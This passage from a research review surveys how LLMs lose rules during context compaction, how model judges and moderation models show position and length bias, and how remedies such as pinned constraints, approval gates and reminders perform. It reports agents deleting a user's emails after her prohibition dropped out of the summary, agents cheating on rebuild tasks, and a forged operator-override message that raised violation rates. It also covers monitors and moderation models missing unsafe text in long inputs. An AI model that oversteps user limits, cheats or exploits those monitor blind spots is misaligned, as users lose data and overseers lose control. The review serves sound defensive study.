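All these experiments used artificial sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which compaction had occurred. A model extracted 269 constraints from the users' messages, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. About 81% were preserved, or about 75% according to a judge from a different model family.

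Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of rules about what not to do or change. The last two rates are imprecise because more than a third of the 269 constraints were requirements for what to build, and the rest were split among six smaller categories. Even so, a sixfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. The model can do that without knowing that one folder is off limits. An agent can recover some lost requirements by rereading the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

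Summaries can still omit constraints when the summariser is told to preserve them. Salle and colleagues included this explicit instruction in the summary prompt for agents rebuilding existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no building on the original. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.73.

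The average loss grew from about one rule in the first summary to about two in the tenth. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule is unlikely to return. But some of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the two OpenAI models compacted more often and dropped more rules. These losses don't explain why agents started to cheat, since the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

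Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses under harsher conditions. On average, only 17% of constraints survived across the methods they tested. They normally added one constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and the open models usually reduced it all to fewer than 900 tokens. They also excluded descriptions of what to build, the kind of instruction that survived best in the real coding sessions.

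Wang and colleagues' experiments also show how position bias can cause a rule to be dropped from the context. In one set of agent sessions, gpt-oss-120b's summaries kept 36% of constraints from the user's first message, 57% from a message in the middle and 80% from the latest one. This is a recency effect rather than a U-shaped curve, and they attribute it to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. When they halved the input to 50,000 tokens, retention rose to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle one, but hardly changed for the latest. If the model leaves a rule out of the summary because of its position, the rule can be missing from every later input.

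Larger context windows mainly delay this. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, compaction works the same way with a million-token window. A long chat that never reaches compaction still contains the user's early messages, so it may need a different remedy.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

These results support storing standing rules separately and putting them back word for word after each compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens each time. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of 84 runs with permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company.

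Software can pin a rule only if it can identify it. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting constraints to a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of session. Compliance rose from about 54% with the summary alone to 93% to 96% with the list attached. They measured compliance mainly with two-option questions, so guessing would have scored 50%.

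The list was least reliable for constraints on actions, the kind that protects an inbox, and included only 88% of them. The small model also restated each constraint in one sentence, which is riskier than keeping the user's exact words because the restatement could change the meaning.

It is also hard to decide which instructions are lasting. Wang and colleagues told the small model to ignore instructions that applied only to the current task, and to leave out uncertain cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" could reasonably be read as a lasting instruction or as one for the current task. Their method also has no step for removing a rule from the list after the user lifts it. If Yue had later approved the deletions, the input would have contained both her approval and the old prohibition.

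A model can still break a pinned rule. When Chen added a recent message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to override the pinned policies, the violation rate rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the policy as one that conversation couldn't override reduced the rate only to 10%. The 13 failures with the restated rule in the inbox test happened without any such message.

Some products already support a form of pinning. Anthropic recommends putting rules that must survive compaction in the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder. In Claude Code, rules that load only when the agent works on certain files become part of the conversation, and compaction summarises them with everything else. OpenClaw can reinsert parts of its AGENTS.md rules file after compaction, but only if the user turns this on.

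OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files before compaction. Tom's Hardware reports that a rule in such a file would effectively have survived compaction, but Yue's rule was only in the chat. The reminder still depends on the model recognising the rule as important, and Yue's agent saved the rule as permanent only after deleting the emails.

### Approval enforced by software

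A more reliable safeguard is a program that blocks a deletion until the user approves it, because it works whether or not the rule is still in the model's input. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes such a system. The computer that would run the agent's command first checks it against the user's settings and a list of permitted programs. The user can require approval for every command or only for those not on the list. The user can also set the software to block any command that needs approval when it can't reach them.

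By default, however, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without requiring approval. Users who want this protection have to turn it on before the agent starts work, because writing "confirm before acting" in the chat doesn't change the setting.

The rules for commands also need to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. If the list permits an email program without restricting how the agent uses it, the agent may be able to delete messages as well as search them without approval. OpenClaw lets users limit permission to commands with particular arguments, so a user could allow searches but still require approval for deletions. Approving every command would be tedious in an inbox with hundreds of messages, and a tired user might start approving them without reading.

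Removing the agent's ability to delete is simpler when the task is only to make suggestions. In the experiment that included the mailbox, Ying and colleagues recorded no violations in the 600 runs where the agent was technically unable to exceed its authority, including the 300 where the summary omitted the limits. An agent with read-only access to Yue's email could still have lost her instruction and made poor suggestions, but it couldn't have deleted anything.

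## Model judges and moderation models

Developers often use one language model to check another. A judge model scores answers or picks the better of two, and companies use its verdicts to compare and train models. Companies also use moderation models to detect unsafe text. If the order or length of the input affects the output of either kind of model, a company can pick the wrong model or miss unsafe text.

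### The swap test

A swap test checks whether a model judge's choice between two answers depends on their order. The judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. A judge unaffected by order picks the same answer both times. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, or whichever comes second, it has chosen a different answer each time.

In June 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, published an audit of 21 judges from nine companies. They used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, and showed each pair in both orders. They defined position bias as

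|P(first answer wins) − 0.5|,

which is zero for a judge with no overall preference for either place. The measure doesn't show whether a judge favours the first answer or the second. For 17 of the judges, they also counted how often a swap changed the verdict, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
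|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

On average, a swap changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so the judges might do better with it on, as thinking models did in question answering.

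Qwen 3 8B had the most position bias, but its verdicts were also the most consistent when it judged the same pair again in the same order. Repeating a test this way can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

When a verdict changes after the answers are swapped, the swap isn't always the cause. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its verdicts and Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9%, but MiniMax M2.7 had only about a tenth of the position bias. The published consistency figures imply that roughly 11% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts would differ between two runs in the same order, compared with about 1% for Qwen 3 8B. Much of MiniMax M2.7's change is therefore probably ordinary instability, while nearly all of Qwen 3 8B's comes from the swap.

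### Balancing the order

Suppose a researcher compares two equally good systems, X and Y, on 1,000 questions, using a judge that picks the second answer 60% of the time.

| Order | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 400 | 600 |
| X always second | 600 | 400 |
| Both orders | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If X always comes first, Y appears to win 60 to 40. Asking more questions would only make this false result look more certain. Judging each question in both orders gives the correct result, 50 to 50. Choosing the order at random for each question would also give about 50 to 50 with half as many judgments, but it wouldn't show which verdicts depend on the order.

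Balancing the order corrects the average but doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. The judge in this example might assess 80% of the pairs on their merits and always pick the second answer in the other 20%, so swapping the order would change 20% of its verdicts. Or it might pick the second answer at random 60% of the time, so swapping would change 52% of its verdicts. The balanced result is 50 to 50 in both cases. One cautious rule is to count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and to treat the remaining pairs as ties.

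Balancing can also understate a real difference. If X were better in 75% of the comparisons, the judge that ignores merit in 20% of the pairs would give X 70% of the wins after balancing.

The example also shows a problem with Norman and colleagues' figures. If a judge always names a winner, the share of verdicts that change must be at least twice the position bias. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 would then mean that at least 38% of its verdicts changed, but the published figure for the same benchmark is 18.9%. The gap may arise because MT-Bench allows ties, which lower the first answer's share of wins even if the judge favors neither place. Or the published bias may be the difference between the two places' shares, which is twice the distance of either share from 0.5. In either case, 0.192 overstates the preference, and the percentages of changed verdicts are easier to interpret.

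### Judging nearly identical answers

Order matters more when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models as judges on pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared and, slightly, in how it was worded. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly, and could declare a tie. When the two versions switch places, a vote for the first should become a vote for the second, and vice versa, while a tie should remain a tie. Swap error was the share of verdicts that broke this rule.

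The average swap error was 31.4%, and even the best judge, Grok 4.1, had an error of 24.4%. Several judges strongly favoured the second version. When asked for their overall preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it about 63% to 65% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick leaned toward the first version. The human annotators picked the first version 51% of the time, but their individual verdicts might still have changed if the order had been swapped.

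GPT-5.4 picked the second version 51% of the time, but swapping the order still changed 13% of its overall preferences when the advertisement had a label and 23% when it didn't. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Its swap error was highest, at about 50%, on the question of which advertisement it would be more likely to click, which a language model may have no stable answer to. Ai and colleagues ran each order once, so they can't separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs.

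A majority vote of all eight judges agreed with the human annotators about as often as the best single judge did, roughly half the time with three possible answers. Training a judge on human preferences, with each pair shown in both orders, helped more than combining the judges. When the advertisements had labels, Qwen3-8B matched 78% of human preferences for the second version but only 20% of those for the first before training. After training, it matched 67% and 49%.

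### Separating preference from position

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show mathematically why one order isn't enough. They use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. Let θ be the judge's real preference for X and β its preference for the first place. Then

log-odds of X when X is first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds of X when X is second = 2θ − 2β.

Distinguishing a preference for X from a preference for its position requires both measurements. θ is a quarter of their sum, and β is a quarter of their difference.

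For example, suppose a judge picks X 50% of the time when X is first and 69% when it is second. The log-odds are 0 and 0.8, so θ is 0.2 and β is −0.2. Without position bias, the judge would pick X about 60% of the time. A researcher who always put X first would conclude that the systems were equal.

This calculation assumes that each judge has one fixed position bias, which is doubtful because Ai and colleagues found that the effect of order varied with the question. GPT-5.4's verdicts changed in opposite directions, which would give a β near zero even though many of them depended on the swap or were unstable.

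Zhang and colleagues also prove that forcing a choice hides ties. If the votes split evenly between X and Y, the judge may rate them equally good in every pair, or it may strongly prefer X in half the pairs and Y in the rest. More forced choices can't distinguish these cases, so judges need the option to declare a tie.

A judge can still be inaccurate when its results are averaged over both orders. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, and averaged the results over both orders whenever a judge compared two texts. On pairs of creative writing, GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 53% of the time, and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, agreed 64% of the time. GPT-5.2 was correct 71% of the time when checking whether a long chain of reasoning reached the right answer. The tasks differed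 in many ways besides length, so these results don't show that longer texts made the judges worse.

### The order of a scoring rubric

Judges that score one answer at a time have no pair of answers to swap, but they still read a list of possible scores, such as a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) arranged five such descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice at each position in the list. Across the ten orders, a judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserved.

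The six open models tested weren't all biased in the same direction. When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the first and last options about 20% to 21% of the time each.

The order of the qualities being scored also affected the scores. When one prompt listed several qualities to score separately, such as coherence and relevance, moving a quality within the list changed Qwen3.5-9B's average score for it by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Across all six judges, 58 of 60 tests showed a significant order effect. A judge can therefore show little bias among the score options and still be sensitive to the order of the qualities.

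The order of the score options could also affect which answer won. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once using scores from the usual order and once using scores averaged over the balanced orders. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any place in the list, it changed on 21% to 38%. Many of the top answers may have been nearly tied, so any small change in scoring would have changed the winner. Comparing rankings from two separate sets of balanced orders would show how often the winner changes without a switch from the usual order.

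Averaging scores over several orders made them agree better with human ratings, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit came from varying the order. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged.

### Changes early or late in a document

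Position within a single document can also affect a judge's score. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate from 0 to 100 how similar two documents were in meaning. The documents were identical except for one sentence, in which the researchers had added a negation, swapped "and" and "or", or replaced a name. They put up to nine sentences before the altered one and up to nine after it.

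GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave lower scores when the change came in the first half of the document, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. In the other five models, the difference was about one point at most. Moving the change from the last sentence to the first had a larger effect. GPT-4o's scores shifted by up to 16.5 points for an added negation, while GPT-5.6 Sol's shifted by less than 3 points in all such comparisons.

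These differences depended on the surrounding text as well as on position. When the other sentences came from an unrelated document, Gemma 4's bias shrank and GPT-4o's reversed for two of the three kinds of change. Scores were also usually higher with unrelated text, perhaps because the altered sentence no longer contradicted anything around it.

All the models gave higher similarity scores to longer documents. This is partly reasonable, since changing one sentence out of 19 leaves about 95% of the sentences unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost perfect scores to 19-sentence documents that differed only by a negation in the middle sentence. But a similarity score would be a poor way to check whether a summary had preserved a safety rule, because losing the "not" from "do not delete anything" reverses the rule while barely changing the document. A judge should check each rule separately.

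### Moderation models and harmless text

Harmless text can also affect a moderation model's verdict on an unsafe passage. *LongGuard*, from August 2026, gives results for 15 moderation models, two of which it counts twice because they have a strict and a loose setting. The researchers added Wikipedia text around safe and unsafe passages to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They put the passage at the start, the end or one of three points between, and measured recall, the share of unsafe passages that a model labelled unsafe.

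Average recall fell from 76% in the shortest inputs to 25% in the longest. The models therefore missed about two-thirds of the unsafe passages they would have caught in a short input. The size of the drop varied widely:

- GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84% to 69%.
- PolyGuard-7B fell from 92% to 50%.
- LlamaGuard3-8B fell from 66% to 15%.
- WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to almost zero, partly because many of its replies to long inputs contained no readable verdict.

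The models recognised safe passages about as well as before, with an average change of only 1.3 percentage points. A score that combined safe and unsafe passages would therefore understate the decline. Recall of unsafe text also fell by 33 to 41 points in the six models tested with real conversations, computer code or Chinese text as filler.

Language models that monitor AI agents also miss more dangerous actions in long transcripts than in short ones.

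### The unsafe text's share of the input

Adding harmless text lengthens the input and reduces the unsafe passage's share of it. Recall fell by 51 points when the researchers added harmless text, but by 18 points, from 85% to 68%, when they added copies of the unsafe passage instead. They attribute most of the decline with harmless text to the passage's shrinking share, and the rest to effects of length such as the limits of the context window.

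The comparison supports this explanation, but repetition also gives the model many chances to detect the passage, besides preserving the share of unsafe text. It puts copies at both the start and the end of the input, so the passage's position can't cause the model to miss it. The extra copies may also offset some of the harm from length, so length could account for more than 18 points. A further test could keep every input at 32,768 words and vary the number of copies among the harmless text.

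Other experiments in *LongGuard* support the idea that attention plays a role. When the researchers let six models use only the unsafe passage, average recall rose from 48% to 70%, so the models could often recognise the passage without the surrounding text. The researchers also took the 5% of attention heads that focused most consistently on unsafe passages and multiplied the attention those heads gave to the passage by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads lowered it slightly. The result is evidence that attention in these heads affects the verdict, but the gain was much smaller than the gain from removing the other text.

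### Checking a long text in pieces

The researchers' main fix was to split the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece separately and label the whole input unsafe if any piece was unsafe. An unsafe passage then makes up a larger share of the text the model checks at once. They used one part of their data to choose the piece size for each model and input length, and left the input whole where splitting didn't help.

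The main measure was F1, a score that penalises both missed unsafe text and false alarms. On the main test, splitting the input raised the average F1 of six models from 65 to 82 out of 100. Across five tests, two of which measured only recall, the average gain was about 22 points. The two Nemotron models gained about 40 points each, but PolyGuard-7B gained nothing.

The cost is more computation and more opportunities for false alarms. If a model wrongly flags a proportion q of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in n pieces is

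1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A 32,768-word document contains 64 pieces of 512 words. If each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, a harmless document of that length would have a 47% chance of at least one. Errors within one document probably aren't independent, so the real figure could be lower. Splitting can also remove context needed to classify a piece correctly. For example, a threat quoted in a news report may look like a real threat without the rest of the report.

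The researchers' second method keeps the input whole and makes the selected attention heads put even more weight on the tokens they already weight most. It divides each attention score by a number τ below 1 before applying softmax. A token that scores two points higher than another normally gets about 7 times as much attention, but with τ = 0.5 it gets about 55 times as much. This method raised results by about 13 points on average across the same five tests and needed little extra computation. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so companies that use a moderation model through another company's service usually can't apply it.

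## Tests of repetition, reminders and other remedies

A moderation model can check a long text in pieces, but an assistant can't, because a rule given in one part of a session has to govern its actions in another. Most remedies for assistants therefore repeat the rule, increase the attention it receives, or train the model to depend less on position.

### Duplicating one instruction

Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested repetition by giving seven models 300 medical multiple-choice questions. An instruction told them to answer under eight headings, such as the facts, the best alternative and a reconsideration, and not to choose an answer until the heading for a provisional answer. The study compared eight conditions, formed by including or omitting the instruction in each of three places: the system prompt, just before the question and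 after the question.

A program checked whether each response carried out all eight steps. It also measured how much of the question's wording the model restated before its provisional answer, giving rarer words more weight.

| Place of the instruction | Passed all eight checks | Question wording restated | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 60.9% |
| System prompt | 88.8% | 72.4% | 60.4% |
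| Before the question | 92.6% | 74.3% | 59.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% | 73.7% | 60.6% |
| System prompt and before | 91.5% | 73.4% | 60.3% |
| System prompt and after | 94.5% | 74.8% | 60.6% |
| Before and after | 93.5% | 76.2% | 59.7% |
| All three | 93.2% | 75.1% | 60.1% |

Most of the benefit came from the first copy. On average, 90.2% of responses passed all eight checks with one copy and 93.2% with two. The share of wording restated rose from 73.4% to 74.8% with the second copy, but responses also became longer. At equal length, the gain was about 0.4 points, which could be chance. Accuracy was 60.2% with either one copy or two.

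Repeating the instruction also made models slightly more likely to break one part of it by committing to an answer too early. The share of responses that did this rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. Another drawback was that the second copy lengthened the text before the provisional answer by 7.5%.

Many of the improvements were too small for a person to notice. A blinded reviewer compared 30 pairs of responses in which only the one given to the duplicated instruction had passed the program's checks. The reviewer preferred that response in 10 pairs and saw no difference in the other 20.

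Small changes in format can still affect results when another program acts on the text. Lavrenko also tested a system that edits a model's reasoning as the model writes it. On 1,000 cases of sudden hearing loss, a second copy raised the system's success rate from 84.2% to 97.1%, although an answer only had to contain the word "steroid" to count as a success. On 1,000 cases of a different kind of hearing loss, where the system had to keep to the right diagnosis, the second copy lowered the rate from 78.6% to 73.8%.

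### Whether to put instructions last

These results don't support a general rule to put instructions last. With a single copy after the question, responses passed the checks less often than with one just before it, and restated about as much of the question as the average for the two earlier positions. Adding a second copy after the question raised the pass rate by 5.7 points when the other copy was in the system prompt, but by only 0.9 points when it was just before the question. Moving a single copy from the system prompt to just before the question raised the pass rate by 3.8 points.

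Other experiments don't support such a rule either. In Ni's study, misleading arguments had more influence when placed before the question than after it. In McMillan's tests of configuration files, compliance was lowest when the instruction was on the last line, though that difference may be due to chance.

According to McMillan, Anthropic recommends putting instructions at the end of the prompt rather than near the start when inputs are long, but no controlled comparison that varied one feature at a time had validated this advice. Lavrenko's experiment used exam questions rather than long documents, so it doesn't refute the advice. A direct test would put the same instruction before, after, or on both sides of 100,000 tokens of documents.

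The advice also suits a single request better than a standing rule. A question about a set of documents can go at the end because the model answers it immediately, but a standing rule placed there won't stay last as the conversation continues unless the software keeps resending it. Anthropic's products put standing rules near the start, in the system prompt or in CLAUDE.md.

### Repeating the whole prompt

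In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt. Because of the causal mask, when answer options come before a question, the model processes them without any information from the question. With repetition, every part of the second copy can use information from the whole first copy.

In early 2025, researchers tested prompt repetition with seven models on seven benchmarks, three of which had two versions, with the question before or after the options. Without step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved 47 of the 70 results and worsened none. The threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four improvements. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain didn't come from length. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy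 at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 from 21% to 97%.

The benefit of repetition mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step: 5 results improved, 1 worsened and 22 did not change significantly. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning often starts by restating the request, which already provides a second copy. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question improved accuracy by an average of 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly but by 0.7 points with default prompts, so thinking models probably have little to gain from it.

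Repetition didn't lengthen the models' answers, and it slowed responses only when Claude models received very long requests. But it doubles the input, so repeating a whole session of 100,000 tokens would add another 100,000, while repeating only a 50-token rule would add 50. These experiments also tested how models answer questions, not whether they keep following a rule.

### Reminders in long sessions

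*Did You Forget What I Asked?* reports that a closing reminder raised compliance with formatting rules from 67–88% to 90–100%. However, the version with the reminder also put the rule under a prominent heading and removed a writing task from the original prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reminder itself contributed. The models had less to do, which may be why they often complied more than they had with the original prompt alone.

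*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a better controlled test. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The same models also rated how strongly each student showed symptoms, from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

| Message to the model | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
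|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | none |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full description of the persona | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Correction written for the latest lapse | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the score had fallen by a set amount worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. The reminders also wore off quickly. With the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points between checks when there was no reminder and hardly changed when there was one. The software removed each reminder after one reply, so the effect might last longer if the reminder stayed in the conversation.

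The tailored corrections may have been less effective than they appeared. The model that wrote them received scores for individual symptoms from the same scale that measured the outcome, so it could target those scores directly. The corrections also required several models to monitor the conversation.

*Drift No More?* (2025) also found that reminders of the goal reduced drift in simulated conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that, in long coding sessions, stating a reminder before the session and again just before the test question was as effective at restoring the assistant's persona as a more elaborate method with a worked example. Maintaining a persona differs from obeying a safety rule, though, because a persona affects every reply, while a safety rule may matter only once.

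### Restating the rule that applies

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested safety rules using 103 tasks, such as deleting a file after backing it up. The user gave the task and the rule, chatted about unrelated subjects for about 6,000 tokens, and then asked the agent to resume. The user restated the rule in one version and mentioned only the task in the other. Each model did every task five times.

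GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the user didn't restate the rule, and in 1.0% when the user did. In the four other large models, the rates were 9% to 10% without the restatement and 0.2% to 2.9% with it. The total length was almost the same in both versions, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

A user who asks the model to delete the file and doesn't mention the backup may no longer want one. But GPT-5.5 broke the rule in only 1.0% of runs when the same request came after a short history, so explaining the failures requires the intervening chat as well as this ambiguity.

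General reminders worked much less well than specific ones. Shen and colleagues tested both on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The general reminder told the model to recover and follow every earlier requirement, while the specific one came from a system that stored each rule and restated the relevant one. The model broke the rule in 31.1% of runs with no reminder, 28.0% with the general reminder and 4.3% with the specific one. The small improvement from the general reminder could be chance. After a general reminder, the model still has to find the relevant rule, which seems to be the difficult part.

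Naming the rule may not be enough once the model has started to break it. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a monitor checked models' work during multi-turn brainstorming and warned them by name about any constraint they had broken. In 65% of cases, the next warning flagged the same constraint, and the models could still recall constraints they were violating. The constraints that triggered warnings were probably the hardest to follow, so the warnings may still have helped.

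Earlier violations may also encourage later ones. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, edited the model's past replies in conversations of up to 50 turns so that they either followed an instruction or broke it. Four open models complied more often when their past replies had followed the instruction, and much less often when those replies had broken it. A reminder may therefore work better before the first lapse than after it. Robinette and colleagues also report that their six remedies improved compliance by up to 79%, which is the best result rather than a typical one.

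### Tokens and needless refusals

The token cost depends on whether reminders stay in the conversation. Suppose software adds a 50-token rule on each of 100 turns. If it removes each copy after the reply, the model processes 5,000 extra tokens in total. If every copy stays, the last input is 5,000 tokens longer, and because the application sends the history again each turn, the total is

50 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 252,500 tokens.

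Needless refusals are harder to assess, because few experiments on reminders measure them. After a long history, restating the rule raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed safely from 76.3% to 88.7%, so the reminder didn't make the model too cautious to finish. But the rule applied in all of those tasks, and a test for needless caution would also include tasks where the rule didn't apply.

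*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested a one-line defensive reminder, added just before the agent acted, in both attacked and harmless cases. In cases where three models had carried out an action planted by an attacker, the reminder redirected them 20% to 52% of the time. In 32 harmless cases, Qwen3-14B still called a tool every time, and 94% of the time it called the same function as without the reminder. With so few cases, the true rate of abandoned tool calls could be as high as 9%.

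Fu and colleagues' system prompt, a broad warning about hidden harms, made GPT-5.2 refuse many more harmless requests. A reminder about one specific action may cause fewer needless refusals, but confirming this would require a test on the same model and requests.

### Increasing attention to an instruction

Software can add a number to a rule's attention scores before softmax turns them into weights, instead of repeating the rule. If a rule receives 5% of a head's attention, adding 2 to each of its scores would raise its share to about 28%.

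*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* tested this on small models told to answer only in French. The share of long outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In eight-turn chats with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share that stayed in French rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%, but this could be chance because each condition had only 32 conversations. As a side effect, the share of long single answers whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

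A constant boost can also give too much attention to an instruction that already has enough. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes a method that boosts attention to the chosen text only when it is too low, and reports better instruction following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Both methods require access to the model's internal calculations.

### Correcting and sorting by attention

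A 2023 method called attention sorting reorders documents by how much attention each receives as the model starts its answer. It puts the documents with the most attention at the end of the context, where many models use text best. The method repeats the sorting several times because a relevant document in a bad position may at first receive too little attention to move far enough.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tried to get the same benefit from one sort. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper. The method first adds up the attention from the first generated token to every token in document i, across all layers and heads. Call this total aᵢ. It then estimates how much attention an irrelevant document would receive at each position, b(p), by setting aside the documents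 with the most attention and fitting a curve to the rest. The corrected score is either

sᵢ = aᵢ − b(pᵢ) or sᵢ = aᵢ / b(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the document's position. If position bias were the only reason for repeated sorting, one sort by sᵢ should work as well as five sorts by aᵢ.

The test used 600 questions, each with about 28,000 tokens of documents, only one of which contained the answer.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
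|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort by raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort by corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts by raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference to the first model, where one ordinary sort already put the right document almost at the end. In the second model, which strongly favoured recent text, it gained 8.7 points but closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Tang and colleagues chose the method's settings using the same questions they used to measure its accuracy, which would normally make the method look better than it is. This makes its failure to match five sorts more convincing, at least for these two older models.

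A likely reason is that the correction can't restore information that the first measurement missed. If a position cuts a document's attention to a tenth, dividing by 0.1 restores the average but also multiplies any random variation by ten. A second sort measures attention again after the document has moved, perhaps to a place where relevant and irrelevant text differ more clearly. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

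Sorting five times also requires processing the input and generating an answer five times. Sorting suits collections of documents better than conversations, where order affects meaning. For example, moving a user's permission to delete files ahead of the original prohibition could make it seem that the prohibition still applies.

### Training on varied positions

Training can reduce position bias without extra work each time the model answers. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023), an early attempt, first extended a model's context window to 8,000 tokens using about 300,000 examples, then trained the model on questions designed to counter the middle drop. The model learned to write notes before answering, including which documents supported the answer. These notes put the important information close to the answer, as does the restatement that often begins a thinking model's reasoning.

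Ma and colleagues' later experiment with randomly placed documents gives clearer evidence that such training works. But both methods train models to find facts. Training a model to follow rules in the same way would require data with rules in varied positions, followed by situations that make the model more likely to break them.

### Remedies by type of failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Known cost |
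|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of an instruction | Position | Factorial experiment with short prompts | Slightly longer answers, more of them premature |
| Whole prompt repeated | Position | 70 tests without reasoning | Twice the input; little gain with reasoning |
| Periodic reminders | Length | 1,200 role-play conversations | Extra tokens; the effect wears off |
| Specific rule restated before the action | Position | Matched tests of seven models | Software must choose the rule; few data on refusals |
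| More attention to the instruction | Position, length | Tests on open models | Internal access; answers that discuss the instruction |
| Documents sorted by attention | Position | Two older models | Internal access; repeated processing |
| Training on varied positions | Position | Before-and-after tests on facts | Retraining |
| Copy of the task at the end | Position, competing text | Nine models on maths problems | Extra tokens |
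| Both orders for a judge | Position | Swap tests | Twice as many judgments |
| Training on instruction priority | Conflict | Before-and-after tests of GPT-5-Mini | Slightly worse ordinary answers |
| Training for long runs | Length; cause not isolated | OpenAI's report, without figures | Not published |
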